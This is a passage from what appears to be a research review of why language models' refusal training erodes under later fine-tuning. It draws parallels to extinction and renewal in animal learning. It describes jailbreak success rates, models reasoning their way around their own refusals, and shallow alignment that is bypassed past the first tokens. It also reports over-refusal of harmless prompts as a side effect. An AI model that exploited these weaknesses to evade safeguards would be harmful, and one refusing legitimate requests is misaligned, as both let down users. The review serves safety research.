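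For a prohibited request, answering could be the old response and refusing the alternative. If a developer follows refusal training with preference training on ordinary conversations, the developer no longer rewards refusals, and some of them disappear. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured this with direct preference optimization on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. The first model lost 1.6 points on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blatant, but 15.5 points on the unsafe half of XSTest, where each prompt is a small edit of a harmless one. Refusals of harmful prompts that closely resemble harmless ones seem to have been the most fragile.

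This looks like resurgence but probably has a different cause. In Shahan and colleagues' test, neither lever produced a reward, whereas people who vote on ordinary conversations mostly reward helpful answers, so the training directly reinforces answering. Off sessions would not help a model, because it learns nothing when all its responses get the same score.

A developer can keep some refusals in the later training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless training in reasoning, began to reason their way around their own refusals, for example by playing down how harmful a request was. A small amount of training on reasoning about safety countered this, and the models kept their reasoning ability.

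### Leaving the place where extinction happened

An extinguished response can also return when nothing changes except the surroundings. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one of two kinds of chamber. One smelled of pine cleaner and had striped walls, and the other smelled of lemon and had plain walls and a different floor. After five daily sessions with food, the rats had four extinction sessions without it. Half the rats had these sessions in the original chamber and half in the other kind. Every rat then spent ten minutes in each kind of chamber, still without food.

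All 32 rats pressed more in the chamber where they had not gone through extinction. Those that returned to the original chamber, where pressing had earned food, pressed over ten times as much there. The earlier food could explain the size of that increase, but leaving the extinction chamber was enough to increase pressing. Rats that had learned and stopped pressing in a single chamber pressed 67.2% more in the other one, where pressing had never earned them anything.

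In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave some rats 12 extinction sessions instead of four. These rats pressed less overall, but the extra sessions did not weaken this kind of recovery, which is called renewal. The researchers conclude that extinction adds new learning, which depends heavily on the context, rather than erasing what an animal has already learned. Results from the rats with a row of levers support this, because returning them to their original chamber briefly brought back both the pressing and their old pattern of presses across the levers.

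Renewal is the closest of these parallels because it needs no new learning, so it could happen even in a deployed model when a prompt's context is one that refusal training did not cover. The ability to answer comes from earlier training, and refusal training may suppress it without removing it. If the suppression depends on features of the training prompts that are unrelated to harm, the model may answer harmful prompts that lack those features.

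*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a broadly similar failure in two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each given a different form of safety training for reasoning models. Both versions refused every time when the harmful aim was explicit, but less reliably when they had to infer it from fragments scattered through a long text. This was even though the training had raised their rate of refusing harmless prompts on XSTest from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

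The comparison with renewal is imperfect because a rat finds the same lever in both chambers, while the model has to do extra work to identify the request. A closer test would keep the request word for word and change only irrelevant material around it. If renewal is a good guide, more refusal training in one format would do little for other formats, and developers should vary the setting, as foodforthought advises.

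### What harmless fine-tuning changes

Further training can weaken refusals even if none of the new data concerns harm. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They made 120 of these with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, using 1,600 harmless examples for each. Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

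How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Seven of the models were trained with LoRA three times on each dataset. Training on the general instructions in Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Two other instruction datasets weakened them in 18 and 15 runs. Math problems did so in only three runs, all with the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on math problems, but began to give a plan after training on Alpaca. Updating all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and the two models trained that way complied with 41 to 84% of harmful requests.

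The loss of refusals is more likely due to generalization than to extinction. In extinction, a response stops being rewarded, as when a pigeon pecks at red and gets nothing, but these models received no harmful requests during fine-tuning, so none of their refusals went unrewarded. They did learn to start answering all sorts of instructions immediately, and this may have spread to harmful requests, much as refusals can spread to harmless ones. General instructions resemble harmful requests more than math problems do, which would explain the difference between datasets. Cao and colleagues leave the cause open.

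They mainly wanted to know whether the fine-tuned models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguished them but refused less. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They probed the activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. The table shows what share of the original $d'$ between harmful and harmless requests remained after fine-tuning, as a median.

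| Measurement | Refusals weakened | Refusals kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Just before the answer, with a newly trained probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| End of the request, prompts from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Just before the answer, prompts from other sources | 0.46 | 0.89 |

At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless requests, and they had moved furthest for the requests the model went on to answer. Models whose compliance had risen more had less separation at this point (a rank correlation of −0.87). In runs that ended with weakened refusals, half of this separation was gone after 25 of the 200 training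 steps.

Like extinction in rats, harmless fine-tuning changed the model's behavior but left much of its earlier learning in place. But a probe shows only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information. Some of the change just before the answer is also unrelated to harm, because a probe for request length lost some of its separation there too. On prompts from other sources, the harm probe also lost some of its separation at the end of the request.

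Findings also conflict on whether training on math problems makes models less safe. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on task data, including the math set GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training of the same model on the same math data. Different training settings or tests could explain the conflict. The random seed also matters, since Cao and colleagues saw differences of up to 26 points between runs with the same model and data.

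The measured loss of refusals also depends on how researchers count them. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for stock phrases misses some refusals after fine-tuning, because the model's style has changed. Such a search would overstate the loss.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, offered an influential explanation for this fragility, which is that alignment can be shallow, mainly affecting how a response begins. Nguyen and colleagues note that getting past the first few tokens is then enough to get past the model's defenses. Cao and colleagues' result fits this account, because the activations changed at the point where the model computes its first word.

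A refusal is fragile when it depends only on how the response opens. Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and otherwise complies in full. The log-odds of refusing are then about 4.6. If fine-tuning on harmless instructions lowers them by 5, the model refuses only 40% of the time and complies the other 60%. If the model also has three later points at which it breaks off a harmful answer half the time, it gives the full answer in only 0.6 × 0.5³, or 7.5%, of cases. Decoupled Refusal Training adds such points by teaching a model to switch to refusing partway through a harmful answer, though fine-tuning could weaken those too.

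Another approach is to have the model reason about safety before it answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained a model from pretraining onward to write regular reflections on safety. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model complied with almost no harmful requests. However, the fine-tuning used a standard chat format, while the test used a modified one that prompted the model to reflect first. This resembles renewal, except that here it helps the developer. The model learned to refuse while writing reflections, was fine-tuned without them, and refused again when the test format prompted it to reflect. The protection therefore depends on the developer controlling the format.

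### Does the form of feedback make a refusal last?

No published study appears to compare how much refusal behavior remains after models trained with graded scores, corrected answers or plain refusals are fine-tuned on the same new data. Cao and colleagues leave even the simpler comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to future work. No study compares all three methods when prompts are reworded either, but Nguyen and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration with a form of preference training. The table shows how often 2,000 harmful prompts with deliberately misleading wording succeeded.

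| Model | Plain demonstrations | Demonstrations with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Reasoning helped much less here than it had on over-refusal. Preference pairs helped a lot, and the models trained on them also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than those trained on plain demonstrations, so they had not just become more reluctant to answer. But the preference training used a different set of prompts, so the result is not good evidence that seeing a rejected response makes refusals sturdier. Nor is it evidence about scores based on severity. The jailbreak results in *Refuse without Refusal*, which kept the requests the same, are better evidence that giving a reason helps.

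How well a model's safety training survives further training seems to depend on how the model learned to be safe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took four models whose safety training had relied on probes of their activations and fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, one model's answers to harmful requests went from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's went from 0.08 to 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary refusal training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. But Meta's training of that model differed in many other ways, including its scale, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

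*HARC* (2026) compared how well several methods held up under fine-tuning meant to undo safety training. Its own method changes only a small part of the model's activity, which helps it avoid over-refusal, but its protection disappeared about as quickly as that of ordinary supervised refusals. A method that changed more of the activity lasted longer. A third appeared to last indefinitely, but only because the model refused nearly everything, including harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse more precisely may therefore make its refusals less durable, at least when someone is trying to undo the training.

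Safe completions could plausibly survive harmless fine-tuning better than flat refusals. If fine-tuning mainly makes a model start answering, it works directly against a refusal that depends on the opening words. A permitted overview already starts as an answer, and it stays within the policy through the choice of details later on. But many fine-tuning datasets reward detailed answers, which could turn an overview into a near miss.

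A test could use the two matched models that Yuan and colleagues built, which differ only in whether they received refusal or safe-completion training. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same general instructions, with several random seeds, and measure the severity of violations before and after. Counting refusals would not be enough, because the safe-completion model starts with fewer flat refusals to lose. They would also need to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear durable. If the opening words are the weak point, the refusal-trained model should more often go straight from refusing to giving full instructions, while the safe-completion model should drift toward slightly too much detail.
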